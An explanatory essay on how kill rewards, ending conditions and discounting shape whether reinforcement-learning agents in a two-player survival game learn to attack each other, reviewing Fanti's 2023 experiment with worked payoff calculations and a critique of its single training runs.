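# How competitive rewards change whether reinforcement-learning agents attack one another

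## How does a learning agent come to attack another?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Training then changes the agent so that it collects more reward. Several agents can train in the same game, and if the game lets them hurt each other, some learn to fight while others learn to leave their opponents alone. Agents develop either behavior in response to what the game rewards and what the other agents are learning at the same time, without a programmer specifying it.

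*Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment* (Fanti, 2023) simulates two agents in a walled room. Each agent is a disc with a health score. It can move, turn, pick up items that restore health, and strike whatever touches the short weapon in front of it. An agent dies when its health falls to zero. A circular safe zone shrinks until it vanishes, and any agent outside it steadily loses health, so an agent cannot survive indefinitely by sitting in a corner.

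One play of the game from start to end is an episode. The ending condition fixes when it stops: either when all agents are dead, or as soon as only one is left. At every time step each agent receives the sum of four amounts, and the designer can set any of them to zero:

- a survival reward, for each step the agent is alive;
- an amount for each step it is dead while the episode goes on;
- a kill reward, for each opponent it eliminates;
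- a death penalty, once, at the step where it dies.

If the only reward is 1 for each step survived, an agent that dies after 300 steps collects 300, whatever happens to its opponent. If a kill also adds 100 and a death subtracts 100, the same agent collects 200 without a kill and 300 with one.

### From reward to habit

At each step the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers describing its own health, position and speed, the location of the safe zone, and the items and opponents in view. It then takes an action, such as pushing forward or striking. The rule that leads from observation to action is called the policy. Here the policy is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers, which outputs probabilities for the possible actions. With an opponent in range, it might give striking a probability of 0.1 and not striking 0.9.

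Training aims at the return, meaning all the rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later ones counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it in this form:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Fanti set it to 0.99, so a reward of 100 counts for about 90 if it is ten steps away and about 37 if it is a hundred steps away. Murphy points out that 1 − γ can also be read as the chance that the game ends at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then has a horizon of roughly a hundred steps. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so an agent could learn to strike only if striking brought a reward at once.

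The return usually changes the policy through a policy-gradient method. OpenAI's *Vanilla Policy Gradient* describes this as raising the probability of actions that lead to higher return and lowering the probability of the others. A second network estimates the return the agent can expect from its present situation, and an action's advantage is the return that follows it minus that estimate. Suppose the estimate is 60 when an opponent comes into range. The agent happens to strike, and the return from that point is 75. The advantage is +15, so the update makes striking more probable in similar situations. If the return had been 40, the update would have made striking less probable. Because the result of a single episode is mostly luck, Fanti's set-up collected 16,384 steps of play before each round of updates.

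Training makes an agent more likely to strike if its earlier strikes led to reward, although the calculation has no term for aggression itself. The reward may come from a kill, or from getting a healing item that the opponent would otherwise have taken.

Fanti used a policy-gradient method called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one round of updates moves the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced it. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

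min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. If striking had a probability of 0.10 and turned out well, the formula offers no further gain once the probability reaches 0.12. The next round starts from there, and nine such rounds take the probability past one half. The limit matters a good deal in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

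The policy usually becomes less random during training, and OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that it can get stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although a very different one would do better. An agent that loses its first fights will strike less often, so it gathers less and less evidence about whether fighting would increase its reward once it had learned to aim. If a trained agent does not attack, attacking may earn less reward in that game, or the agent may have stopped trying before it could find out.

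### When the opponent is learning too

All this is ordinary trial and error when the opponent's behavior is fixed, but it is harder when both agents are learning. Researchers usually describe that situation as a Markov game, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how everyone's actions together change the state, and a separate reward function for each player. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) notes that such a game has no single optimal policy, because each agent's best response depends on the policies of the others.

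An agent's expected return can therefore change while its own policy stays the same. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes this point formally. For example, an agent that has learned to walk up to healing items can safely reach one beside its opponent as long as the opponent holds fire. Once the opponent has learned to strike, the same walk is fatal. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used the simplest training method available, in which each agent treats the other as part of its environment. That environment keeps changing as the other agent learns, so the usual guarantees that learning will converge no longer hold.

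Agents often learn through self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. A similar method is to have one network control all the agents, as Fanti did. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) explains that agents with the same network behave identically when they observe the same thing, unless the observation also includes a label identifying each agent. Fanti's observations include this label, so the two agents could in principle learn to behave differently. Even so, *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats a shared network with identity labels as equivalent to simple self-play when the game is competitive.

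Because both agents use the same parameters, an update that makes one more likely to attack will tend to make the other more likely to attack too. An agent may earn a high reward by attacking a harmless opponent, but that opponent will soon start attacking too. Similarly, an agent that learns not to attack will mostly meet opponents that don't attack either.

### Zero-sum games, dilemmas and equilibria

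A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals another's loss. A duel that gives the winner 1 and the loser −1 is zero-sum, and the two duellists have nothing to gain from a truce. Fanti's room is not zero-sum. Both agents collect the survival reward while both are alive, so a peaceful pair can do well together.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. According to Murphy, self-play provably reaches one in zero-sum games where the players can see everything, but in other games it can cycle. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) points out that the outcome of an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

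In a social dilemma, each agent is tempted to act in a way that leaves all of them worse off if they all do it. The table uses Leibo and colleagues' payoffs for the best-known example, the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the two choices renamed to suit the arena. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first and the opponent's second.

| | Opponent holds fire | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds fire** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
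| **Agent attacks** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agent gets one point more by attacking, whatever the opponent does. The same is true for the opponent, so both attack, which is the only equilibrium. Each gets 1 point, though both could have had 3 if neither had attacked.

The payoffs in the table give an agent two reasons to attack, called greed and fear. Greed is the gain from attacking an opponent that holds fire (4 against 3), and fear is the loss from holding fire against an opponent that attacks (0 against 1). Leibo and colleagues call a game a social dilemma if it contains at least one of these and if mutual restraint is better than mutual attack, being the only victim, or an even chance of being the attacker or the victim. Chicken has greed without fear, because a fight between two attackers is the worst outcome for both. Stag Hunt has fear without greed. The distinction matters for making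 agents peaceful. An agent that attacks only out of fear has no reason to attack once its opponent reliably holds fire, but this doesn't work against greed, because the gain comes from attacking a peaceful opponent.

In a real game, agents follow policies over hundreds of steps rather than choosing once whether to attack. To fill in a table like this one, Leibo and colleagues took policies that differed in how aggressive they had become during training, played them against each other many times, and averaged the returns.

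### Telling a hunter from an opportunist

An agent can treat its opponents in three broadly different ways.

| Behaviour | Opponent out of reach | Opponent in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding combat | Keeps away or takes no notice | Holds fire, or moves off |
| Opportunistic attack | Takes no notice | Strikes |
| Seeking combat | Goes after it | Strikes |

Kills per episode, which Fanti recorded throughout training, is the easiest measure, but it does not reliably distinguish opportunism from hunting because it depends on both how often the agents meet and how often a meeting ends in a kill. An opportunist that meets its opponent in half of all episodes and kills it in 60% of those meetings would average 0.3 kills per episode. So would a hunter that finds its opponent in every episode but kills it in only 30% of them because the opponent flees. A shrinking safe zone makes the count even harder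 to interpret, since it pushes agents together whether or not either is seeking a fight.

Leibo and colleagues counted attacks instead. They divided the number of attack actions by the time both agents were in play, so that periods with nobody to shoot at did not lower the rate. This measure includes failed attacks, which a kill count misses, but it also includes strikes at empty air and, in a room like Fanti's, at boxes. Counting only the steps when an opponent is in reach would separate agents that refrain from attacking from those that do not. It would still not identify the hunters, because they differ from other agents in how they move before the opponent is in reach.

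Fanti watched the trained agents play over multiple episodes and described what they did. Watching can reveal a chase that no count of strikes would show, but it relies on the observer's judgement, since an agent moving towards its opponent may be heading for the healing item behind it. The categories of behaviour also have no sharp boundaries. Leibo and colleagues place aggressiveness on a continuous scale and set cut-offs along it.

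### Direct and indirect incentives

A kill reward is a direct incentive to attack because it rewards the kill itself. An incentive is indirect if the kill earns no reward but improves the agent's prospects afterwards. The clearest example is the Gathering game of Leibo and colleagues, in which two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each. Either agent can fire a beam, and two hits remove the other for a fixed time. Hitting earns no reward, so the only incentive is the apples that the rival would otherwise have eaten. The safe zone in Fanti's room can also create an indirect incentive, because towards the end it may not have space for two agents.

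The size of an indirect incentive depends heavily on the discount factor. Suppose removing a rival for 50 steps gives the agent one extra apple every five steps, or ten in all. At γ = 0.99, those apples are worth about 7.7 at the moment of the decisive hit. At γ = 0.9, they are worth about 1.4, which may be less than the reward the agent gives up while aiming. Discounting hardly affects a kill reward, because it arrives at the step of the kill.

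Policy-gradient training adds direct and indirect incentives into one return without distinguishing between them. Indirect incentives should be harder to learn from, because their benefits arrive over many steps and are mixed with the effects of other events. They are also easier for a designer to overlook. Setting the kill reward to zero removes the direct incentive but leaves every indirect one in place. Some of these discourage killing. For example, if the episode ends when one agent is left, an agent that kills its last opponent also stops earning its own survival reward.

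## What happened when a survival game paid agents more to kill?

Fanti trained pairs of agents in the walled room under three reward schemes, labelled low, medium and high competitiveness. A kill earned 100 under high competitiveness and nothing under the other two. The agents nevertheless killed most often under low competitiveness, though they did not learn to hunt each other under any scheme. They learned to hold fire under medium competitiveness, and they played erratically and rarely killed under high.

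### The room and its contents

At the start of each episode, the simulation places agents and objects in randomly chosen cells of the room. An agent moves by applying forces to its own body, so it has momentum and can overshoot. It sees what is in a cone in front of it, unless another body blocks the view. Its weapon's range lies entirely inside that cone, so an agent that does not attack an opponent within range has not simply failed to see it.

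Each agent chooses at every step whether to attack. If it attacks and something with health is within reach, the target loses health and the simulation records the attacker as the cause. When an agent dies from being outside the safe zone, no agent is credited with the kill. There is no penalty for an attack that hits nothing, because no part of the reward depends on the act of attacking.

An agent picks up healing items by touching them and carries them in a small inventory. It can use an item, keep it, or give it to another agent, and it drops everything it is carrying when it dies, so in principle a killer could loot its victim. But health has no upper limit, and an item adds as much to a healthy agent as to a dying one.

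Some variants also contain boxes. A box has its own health, and an agent that breaks one gets an item that it can later place elsewhere as a box. From then on, only the agent that first broke the box can break it again, so an agent could in principle build itself a shelter.

Being outside the shrinking safe zone does much less damage per step than being hit, so an agent can survive a short trip outside more easily than a fight.

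### What the agents were paid

At each step an agent receives

r = r_alive · A + r_dead · (1 − A) + r_kill · K + r_death · D

A is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 afterwards, K is the number of opponents it kills at that step, and D is 1 at the step where it dies and 0 otherwise. The three levels of competitiveness determine the ending condition and set the four amounts as follows.

| Level | Each step alive | Each step dead | Each kill | Dying | Episode ends when |
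|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | all agents are dead |
| Medium | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | one agent is left |
| High | +1 | −1 | +100 | −100 | one agent is left |

With two agents, the −1 for each dead step under "medium competitiveness" hardly ever applies, so it gives them little reason to outlast each other. The first death leaves one agent alive, which ends the episode before the dead agent can lose more than a point or so. Both agents therefore earn practically the same amount in every episode, whoever wins. Fanti notes that their returns differ by only 1, so little that the two curves look like one in the plots.

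### Training

Fanti trained each variant for 10 million steps of play, enough for about 610 rounds of PPO updates, and stopped a round early if the new policy had moved too far from the old one. In preliminary runs with a fixed number of updates, the policy either collapsed or improved much more slowly. In other preliminary runs, the agents received information about the whole room during training, including objects outside their view. These agents explored slightly less in search of items, so Fanti hid objects outside their view during training too.

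The advantage of an action came from a method called generalized advantage estimation. It looks at each step for a surprise, meaning the difference between what the second network had predicted and what then happened:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(s) is the return that the second network expects from situation s. If it expects 60 before a strike and 75 after it, and the step itself pays 1, the surprise is 1 + 0.99 × 75 − 60, or about 15. The advantage of an action adds up the surprises that follow it, with later ones counting for less:

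A = δ₀ + (γλ)δ₁ + (γλ)²δ₂ + …

Fanti set λ to 0.95. At that setting, a surprise 20 steps later counts for about 29% of its size, and one 100 steps later for about 0.2%. A strike's distant consequences can still affect the decision to strike, but mainly through the second network, once it has learned to predict them.

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) used the same γ, λ and PPO clipping range in a two-player game where agents compete to own the squares of a grid. With this method, the trained agents beat a randomly acting opponent in 77.1% of games on average. In the only run that used plain discounted returns instead, the agent won 9.6%.

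### The four free-for-all variants

| Payments | Boxes | Kills per episode | With an opponent in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No | Highest of the four, but below 1 | Agents almost always strike |
| Medium | No | Almost zero by the end of training | Agents almost stop striking |
| Medium | Yes | Close to zero, rising very slowly | Agents hold fire |
| High | Yes | Close to zero, rising slowly | Fanti does not describe it |

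In all four variants, returns and the use of healing items rose throughout training. The agents learned to follow the safe zone and collect the healing items they saw. In the low and medium variants, they often survived until the zone had vanished, then rushed around looking for items to keep them alive a little longer.

In the low condition, the number of kills rose early in training and then settled at a noisy but roughly constant level. Fanti saw no sign that the agents were looking for each other, but they almost always struck when they met, which makes them opportunists as defined in the earlier table. A count below one kill per episode can still be high, because each agent has only one opponent and an episode cannot contain more than one kill unless the two kill each other at the same moment.

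In the medium condition without boxes, kills fell almost to zero. The agents constantly struck at empty air but nearly stopped striking when an opponent came within reach. This is good evidence of learned restraint, because an agent that had merely lost the habit of attacking would also have stopped striking at empty air.

The agents in the medium variant with boxes were just as peaceful but behaved differently, attacking only when a box was in reach. They rarely put a box down again, so nobody built shelters. Kills rose slowly during training but stayed close to zero. Fanti calls the agents in both medium variants "pacifist". But they did not run away from each other, and Fanti thought fights might still develop if training concentrated on the end of the episode, when the safe zone no longer has space for both agents.

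Under high, the agents were much less reliable. They often wandered outside the safe zone or ignored healing items in plain view, and they used far fewer of these items than agents in the other variants. Fanti saw mostly three kinds of episode:

- One agent killed the other early on, and both earned little.
- The agents left each other alone until the shrinking zone forced them out, and earned a lot.
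- An agent died because it had failed to follow the zone.

Fanti describes how these episodes went but not what the agents usually did when they met, so the few kills in the high condition don't show that the agents held back. Agents that die early outside the zone have fewer chances to meet, so the count would be low even if they attacked at every opportunity.

Fanti concludes that agents in most of the non-pacifist variants spread out over the map to avoid being killed, and so learned to avoid combat. This fits the team variants, where agents did spread out, but not the low free-for-all, where they struck almost every opponent they met.

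### What changed besides the kill reward

Between the low and high variants, the agents surprisingly killed more in the one that gave no reward for killing. But the two variants differ in the ending condition, the reward for dead steps, the kill reward, the death penalty and the presence of boxes, and any of these could explain the difference in kills.

The clearest comparison in the experiment is between the low and medium variants without boxes. They differ in the ending condition and the payment for dead steps, but that payment hardly ever applies with two agents, so the ending condition is the only sizable difference. Under low, a killer plays on alone and keeps earning, while under medium the kill ends the episode. Neither variant rewards the kill itself, so the comparison can't show the effect of rewarding kills.

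The high and medium-with-boxes versions differ in both the kill reward and the death penalty. Because the agents share one network, they should be about equally good at fighting. In an even fight, each has an equal chance of gaining or losing 100, so the reward and penalty cancel out on average. The death penalty may also discourage fighting more than the kill reward encourages it. *TABX* (2026), which presents a simulator for team battles, reports that a reward of −1 for losing often makes agents avoid combat, even though they get +1 for winning. To discourage this, the simulator gives one of the teams a loss whenever time runs out with both sides equally healthy. Fanti's game had no version with the kill reward but without the death penalty, which would have separated the two effects.

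Boxes seem to have mattered least. The two medium variants differed only in whether they had boxes, and agents in both refrained from attacking one another. However, boxes gave the agents something else to strike, and Fanti did not test the low variant with boxes or the high variant without them.

The name "free-for-all" is also somewhat misleading, because the game has only two players. No third agent can profit from a fight between the other two or attack the weakened winner. Fanti's team variants had four agents in two teams of two. They produced no hunters either, although agents given medium rewards for killing did strike opponents.

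### Did the agents under high choose badly or learn badly?

Incentives alone don't easily explain the poor play under high. An agent that dies outside the safe zone loses its future survival rewards under both medium and high, and under high it loses 100 more. Agents under high therefore had a stronger reason to follow the zone but followed it less consistently, so something probably went wrong in learning.

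Large rewards are one possible cause. In the high setting, an agent that normally gets 1 per step occasionally gains or loses 100 at once. These jumps are hard to predict, and they may have obscured the smaller differences from which an agent learns to stay inside the zone or turn towards a healing item. Singh found a more extreme case of badly scaled rewards. A programming error gave agents the reward again at every step for squares they had already secured, so their returns ranged from −10,000 to +10,000. After 84,000 episodes, the agent beat an opponent that acted at random in only 26.8% of games.

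That agent also had four other faults, including inputs on very different scales and no reward for winning. Singh did not test the effect of the reward error alone, and jumps of 100 are small beside returns of 10,000, so this explanation of the erratic play under high is only plausible. It would be fairly easy to test by dividing all the payments by 100 or having the second network predict rescaled returns. Neither change would alter which policy earns the most. If the agents then followed the zone reliably, the kill count under high would be much easier to interpret.

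Poor control of movement may also explain at least the lack of hunting. In all variants, agents sometimes missed a healing item because they were moving too fast. An agent that cannot stop at a stationary item will struggle to keep a short weapon on a moving opponent. Its early chases would mostly fail, so it might stop hunting before it became good at it.

### One run of each variant

Fanti shows one set of training curves per variant and mentions no repeated runs. Chance affects training through, for example, the network's initial values and the places where items appear, so researchers usually repeat it with different random seeds, which change these chance outcomes. Without repeats, it is unclear whether a difference between two variants comes from the rewards or from luck.

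Luck can matter a great deal when agents learn together. *Hidden Agenda* (Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2022) trained five agents in a game where one of them, the impostor, tries to freeze the other four before they can finish a task or vote it out. The training was run ten times with the same rewards, for a billion steps each. In five runs the impostor ended up winning by freezing the others. In three the others learned to vote it out, and in two they mostly won by finishing the task. Someone who saw only one run might have concluded that these rewards produce a successful attacker, or a helpless one.

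But repeated runs sometimes produce the same result. When Kopparapu and colleagues trained a simpler kind of agent in the same game, the impostor ended up dominating in all ten runs. Fanti's results could be just as consistent across runs.

One reason for such splits is that a game can have several equilibria, and where learning starts can decide which one the agents reach. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, tested this with Stag Hunt, the dilemma that has fear but no greed. They started ordinary policy-gradient learners from 441 combinations of policies, and the learners ended up cooperating from 27% of them, although the payoffs were the same every time. If holding fire and attacking are both stable in Fanti's room, the chance outcomes of a few early fights could decide which one a run ends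 with.

The two medium variants, which had the same payments but separate training runs, provide a partial check. Both produced agents that held fire. If the payments had no effect and each run had an even chance of ending in attack or restraint, attack under low and restraint in both medium variants would occur one time in eight. This is weak evidence for an effect of the ending condition.

The evidence for a difference between high and medium payments is weaker, because kills were close to zero in both and only one run had the high payments. Small differences between single runs could easily be noise. In Singh's experiment, ten runs with identical settings produced agents that beat the random opponent in anywhere from 55.7% to 93.9% of games. The same problem occurred outside games when *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward schemes for training a language model, with three runs each. Under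 one scheme, the measured effect was positive in two runs and negative in the third, and the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the schemes.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how many repeats are enough for a set of simulated robot tasks. The uncertainty about average performance shrank quickly up to five runs and slowly after that, and they settled on ten. Repeating Fanti's experiment would not have taken very long. Fanti timed the simulation on a laptop at about 0.76 milliseconds per step in the low condition and 1.04 in the high condition, so a run of ten million steps takes between two and three hours, not counting network updates. Ten runs in the low condition could have been simulated within a day.

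### Ten million steps

Fanti acknowledges that training was much shorter than in related work, and compares it with *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019). In that study, agents played hide-and-seek in a room with movable objects. They went through six phases of strategy and learned, among other things, to build shelters from boxes. They needed 31.7 billion steps to reach the fourth phase, more than 3,000 times as many as each of Fanti's variants received. Given this difference, it is unsurprising that Fanti's agents did not use their boxes.

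More recent work shows how much a conclusion can depend on when training stops. In *MARL-BattleGrounds*, Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy (2026) trained teams of five fighters with a form of PPO. After 40 million steps, four times as many as Fanti used, their strongest learner lost to all three hand-programmed opponents. After 250 million, it won 579 of 600 games against them. Team combat with five kinds of fighter is harder to learn than Fanti's game, so the figures do not carry over directly. But they show that an agent's failure to fight well after 10 million steps is weak evidence about what it would eventually learn.

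This objection applies most strongly to the result in the high condition, where kills were still rising when training ended. In the low condition, kills had leveled off, which makes a later change less likely, though a plateau can also mean that the agents are stuck in a local optimum.

### Behavior judged by eye

Besides rewards and kills, Fanti recorded only the healing items used and the boxes placed. Fanti did not count how often an agent struck when an opponent was in reach, or how often it moved towards an opponent when no item was nearby, so the claims about whether agents sought out opponents or refrained from attacking them rest mainly on observation.

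Some of these observations are more reliable than others. An agent that strikes constantly and then stops when an opponent arrives is easy to spot, and the falling number of kills supports this observation. But an observer could easily miss a weak tendency to approach the opponent.

Simulations can record such behavior automatically. Hawili and colleagues log up to 11,192 measurements per game, including damage, healing and the formation of each team. Answering Fanti's question would require only two measurements, one of how often an agent strikes when an opponent is in reach and one of whether it moves toward an opponent it can see but not reach. Baker and colleagues also used statistics to track their agents, and warned that judging behavior by observation will become intractable as environments grow more complex.

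Fanti also watched agents play only against copies of themselves. A pacifist agent met only opponents that did not attack, so we don't know how it would react to an attack. Singh shows that agents can be badly prepared for a change of opponent. As two agents kept training against each other, one still won about half of its games against its partner, but its success rate against a randomly acting opponent fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Putting one of Fanti's low agents in a room with a medium agent would show whether the medium agent defends itself, flees or gets killed.

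### The repairs Fanti proposed

Fanti lists four flaws in the design, one of which is that health has no upper limit. A healing item is therefore always worth the same, so agents use it as soon as they pick it up. They never have anything to share, and their killers find nothing to loot. Fanti suggests capping health, so that an agent at full health would gain nothing from using an item immediately and would have a reason to save it. This could well make the game more violent, because agents would be carrying something worth taking.

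Another flaw, Fanti argues, is that the kill reward and death penalty are too small to make agents play very differently under high than under medium. An agent that avoids an early fight may collect much more from surviving than it would from the kill. Fanti suggests either increasing the kill reward or removing it and relying on indirect competition, but tested neither. If the kill reward increased and the death penalty stayed the same, the two would no longer cancel out in an even fight, so a new result might come from the balance between them as much as from the size of the reward.

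The other two flaws are that the rewards let teams tolerate careless members and that the controls may be too crude for precise movement. Fanti proposes different rewards or rules that encourage teamwork to address the first flaw, but makes no specific proposal for the controls. Agents might need better controls before any of them could hunt successfully.

Fanti recommends training fewer variants for longer. Fanti trained eight variants, four of them with teams, for a total of 80 million steps. The same number of steps would have been enough for four runs each of the low and high variants, with the same items in both.

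## When is killing an opponent worth more than leaving it alive?

Fanti discusses the incentives to kill only in words. The new calculations below estimate what Fanti's agents could gain from a kill by applying the published rewards, ending conditions and discount factor to a simplified encounter.

An agent has an opponent within reach. If it attacks, exactly one of them dies immediately: the opponent with probability p, or the attacker with probability 1 − p. If it does not attack, both survive without fighting for T more steps. Neither agent receives any reward after the episode ends. This is the usual convention. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes the end of an episode as a state that the agent never leaves and where the reward is always zero.

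With a survival reward of 1 per step, T steps of peace are worth

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of a reward of 1 per step is 39.5 over 50 steps, 63.4 over 100 and 86.6 over 200. The sum never exceeds 100, however long the agent lives.

Comparing returns like this can help predict what agents will learn. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved a result of this kind for simple versions of two learning methods in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. If every action that a set of policies prescribes brings the agent a strictly higher discounted return than the alternatives, learners that come close to those policies will settle on them. The proof doesn't cover large neural networks or show that learners will get close in the first place.

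### When the kill ends the episode

Under medium competitiveness, a kill earns no reward and ends the game. The winner of a fight therefore gets practically nothing, like the loser, while 200 steps of peace are worth 86.6. Attacking isn't worthwhile at any value of p, because even an agent that is certain to win would give up its own future rewards.

A peace like this doesn't require the agents to remember who attacked whom. Geng and colleagues analysed a repeated game in which each player can give up c of its own payoff to help the other. Help is worth b₁ in a productive state and a smaller amount, b₂, in a degraded one. If either player refuses to help, both are in the degraded state at the next step. The players see only which state they are in. Always helping is stable if γ > c/(b₁ − b₂), so with c = 1, b₁ = 4 and b₂ = 2, γ must be above 0.5. A kill in Fanti's medium game is much harsher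 than a degraded state because no reward follows it.

The medium rewards discourage attacks and also favor helping the opponent. Since both incomes stop at the first death, the healthier agent would gain by giving its healing items to the weaker one. The agents never learned to do this in ten million steps of training. Learning not to attack is easy because an agent only has to strike less, but to share, it must keep an item, carry it to the opponent and hand it over, and this long sequence brings a benefit only at the end of the episode.

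### When the killer plays on

When competitiveness is low, an agent that kills an opponent still earns a reward of 1 per step, and it has removed a threat and a rival for the healing items. It gives up nothing by attacking, since it can attack while moving.

An agent also can't easily take revenge on an opponent that hits it. It observes each opponent's health, position and movement but not whether that opponent is attacking, and the network Fanti describes has no memory of earlier steps. After a hit, the agent can see that its own health is low, but not that it has just dropped or which opponent hit it.

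Going out to look for a fight is a different matter. Suppose an agent would live another 200 steps beside its opponent and 250 without it. (These figures are only an illustration, because Fanti did not measure how much longer a lone agent lives.) The two lives are worth 86.6 and 91.9, so the opponent's death is worth only 5.3 points. If the opponent fights back, attacking pays when

p × 91.9 > 86.6

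or p > 0.94. An agent has little reason to seek out an opponent that might kill it. Once the two are in reach of each other and the opponent is likely to strike anyway, though, holding fire no longer buys any peace. This agrees well with how the low agents behaved, striking nearly every opponent they met without looking for any.

### When the kill pays 100

Fanti's explanation for the few fights under high competitiveness is that surviving may earn much more than a kill. This is true if one simply adds up the rewards, since an agent with 300 steps left can earn 300 by surviving, compared with 100 for a kill.

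But the agents learned from discounted rewards, not from that sum. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) distinguishes the goal of a task from the method of training, and it leaves out discounting when it evaluates a reward function. It also notes that nearly all the papers it examined discount future rewards to help the agent learn. At Fanti's γ of 0.99, endless survival was worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, the same as the kill reward, so survival could never be worth more than a kill.

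Now take an agent that is sure to win whenever it attacks. Killing now is worth 100. Waiting T steps and then killing is worth

100(1 − γ^T) + 100γ^T = 100

The timing of the kill makes almost no difference to the agent's return, although details such as the survival reward for the step of the kill shift the result by about a point. More generally, waiting one step replaces a kill reward of K with 1 + γK, which is higher when K is below 1/(1 − γ).

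Without discounting, a sure winner should always delay the kill until the last possible moment. Fanti mentions that this may happen for some values of the kill reward. In a small puzzle built by Pardo and colleagues, a jump earns a reward of 1 and every step after it brings a penalty of 1, so the best plan is likewise to stand still until just before time runs out and then jump.

Few fights have a certain winner, so the death penalty matters. Attacking now is worth 100p − 100(1 − p), or 200p − 100. If the peace ends in an even fight, in which the expected gain and loss cancel out, waiting is worth 100(1 − γ^T). Attacking now is better only if

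p > 1 − γ^T / 2

The answer changes if the peace ends another way. The shrinking zone may kill one of the two agents, with each equally likely to die first. Neither then gets the kill reward, so this ending is worth −50 on average. Alternatively, the agent may be certain to die. The table gives the win probability above which attacking now has a higher expected reward than waiting.

| Steps of peace | Ends in an even fight | Zone kills one of the two | Agent is sure to die |
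|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 200 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* uses the same kind of comparison, between a certain outcome and a gamble, to test reward functions for self-driving cars. It calculates the probability of success at which a reward function scores a trip as highly as staying parked. Seven of the nine published functions it tested failed without any need to calculate this probability, because they scored a trip that ends in a crash above not driving at all.

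Early in an episode of Fanti's game, the break-even values are high. An agent facing an equal has p = 0.5, so attacking is worth nothing and any period of peace is better. The risk of losing, rather than the size of the survival income, could deter it. Towards the end, an agent with no other option should attack even if it will probably lose. Pardo and colleagues point out that agents may take more risks as the time limit approaches if they can tell how much time is left. Fanti's agents can estimate this roughly from the size of the safe zone.

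The agents can also see their opponent's health. If the high agents had learned what these rewards favor, they would have attacked weak opponents and spared healthy ones. A record of both agents' health at each attack would show whether they did.

### Greed and fear under the three reward schemes

So far the opponent's behavior has been fixed, but the opponent may attack too. We can use the same assumptions to work out the four outcomes of a dilemma. In the next table, peace lasts 200 steps, a lone attacker always wins, and two attackers have even chances. In the "low" case, the survivor of a fight lives 250 steps. In the "high" case, the peace ends in an even fight.

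| What happens | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold fire | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| Only the agent attacks | 92 | 0 | 100 |
| Both attack | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the opponent attacks | 0 | 0 | −100 |

The medium condition poses no dilemma, because an agent gains nothing by attacking, whatever its opponent does. The low and high conditions are both Prisoner's Dilemmas. In the low condition, greed gives an agent a slight incentive to attack (92 against 87), and fear gives it a strong one (46 against 0). Both incentives are stronger in the high condition.

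These payoffs explain why the low and medium agents differ, but not why the high agents killed less than the low ones. If anything, the high agents should have killed more. Allowing for failed attacks doesn't help much, because over 200 steps the greed disappears when the win probability falls below 0.94 under low and 0.93 under high. The high agents' few kills therefore probably reflect erratic play more than good judgement about the rewards.

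If lone attackers often lose, both games become Stag Hunts, where agents have reason to attack out of fear but not greed, and both peace and war are stable. Geng and colleagues found that learners in a simple Stag Hunt spend more of their time cooperating if cooperation is also the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or not. Under high with 100 steps of peace, holding fire is the better choice against such a partner only if a lone attacker wins less than about 66% of the time. Agents could therefore have good reason to keep an existing peace but still be unlikely to reach one.

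### How far ahead the agent looks

How a higher discount factor affects an agent's caution depends on whether the killer keeps playing after the kill. The next table repeats the calculation for 200 steps of peace with three discount factors. Each cell gives the win probability above which attacking has a higher expected return than peace.

| γ | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | practically 1 | never pays | 0.55 |
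| 0.99 | 0.94 | never pays | 0.93 |
| 0.999 | 0.82 | never pays | never pays |

In the high condition, an agent that looks further ahead becomes more peaceful, because a kill would cut off a future it values more. At γ = 0.999, the 200 steps are worth 181 in discounted reward, so even an agent sure to win would prefer them to an immediate kill. In the low condition, looking further ahead makes attacking more attractive, because the benefit of being alone comes much later.

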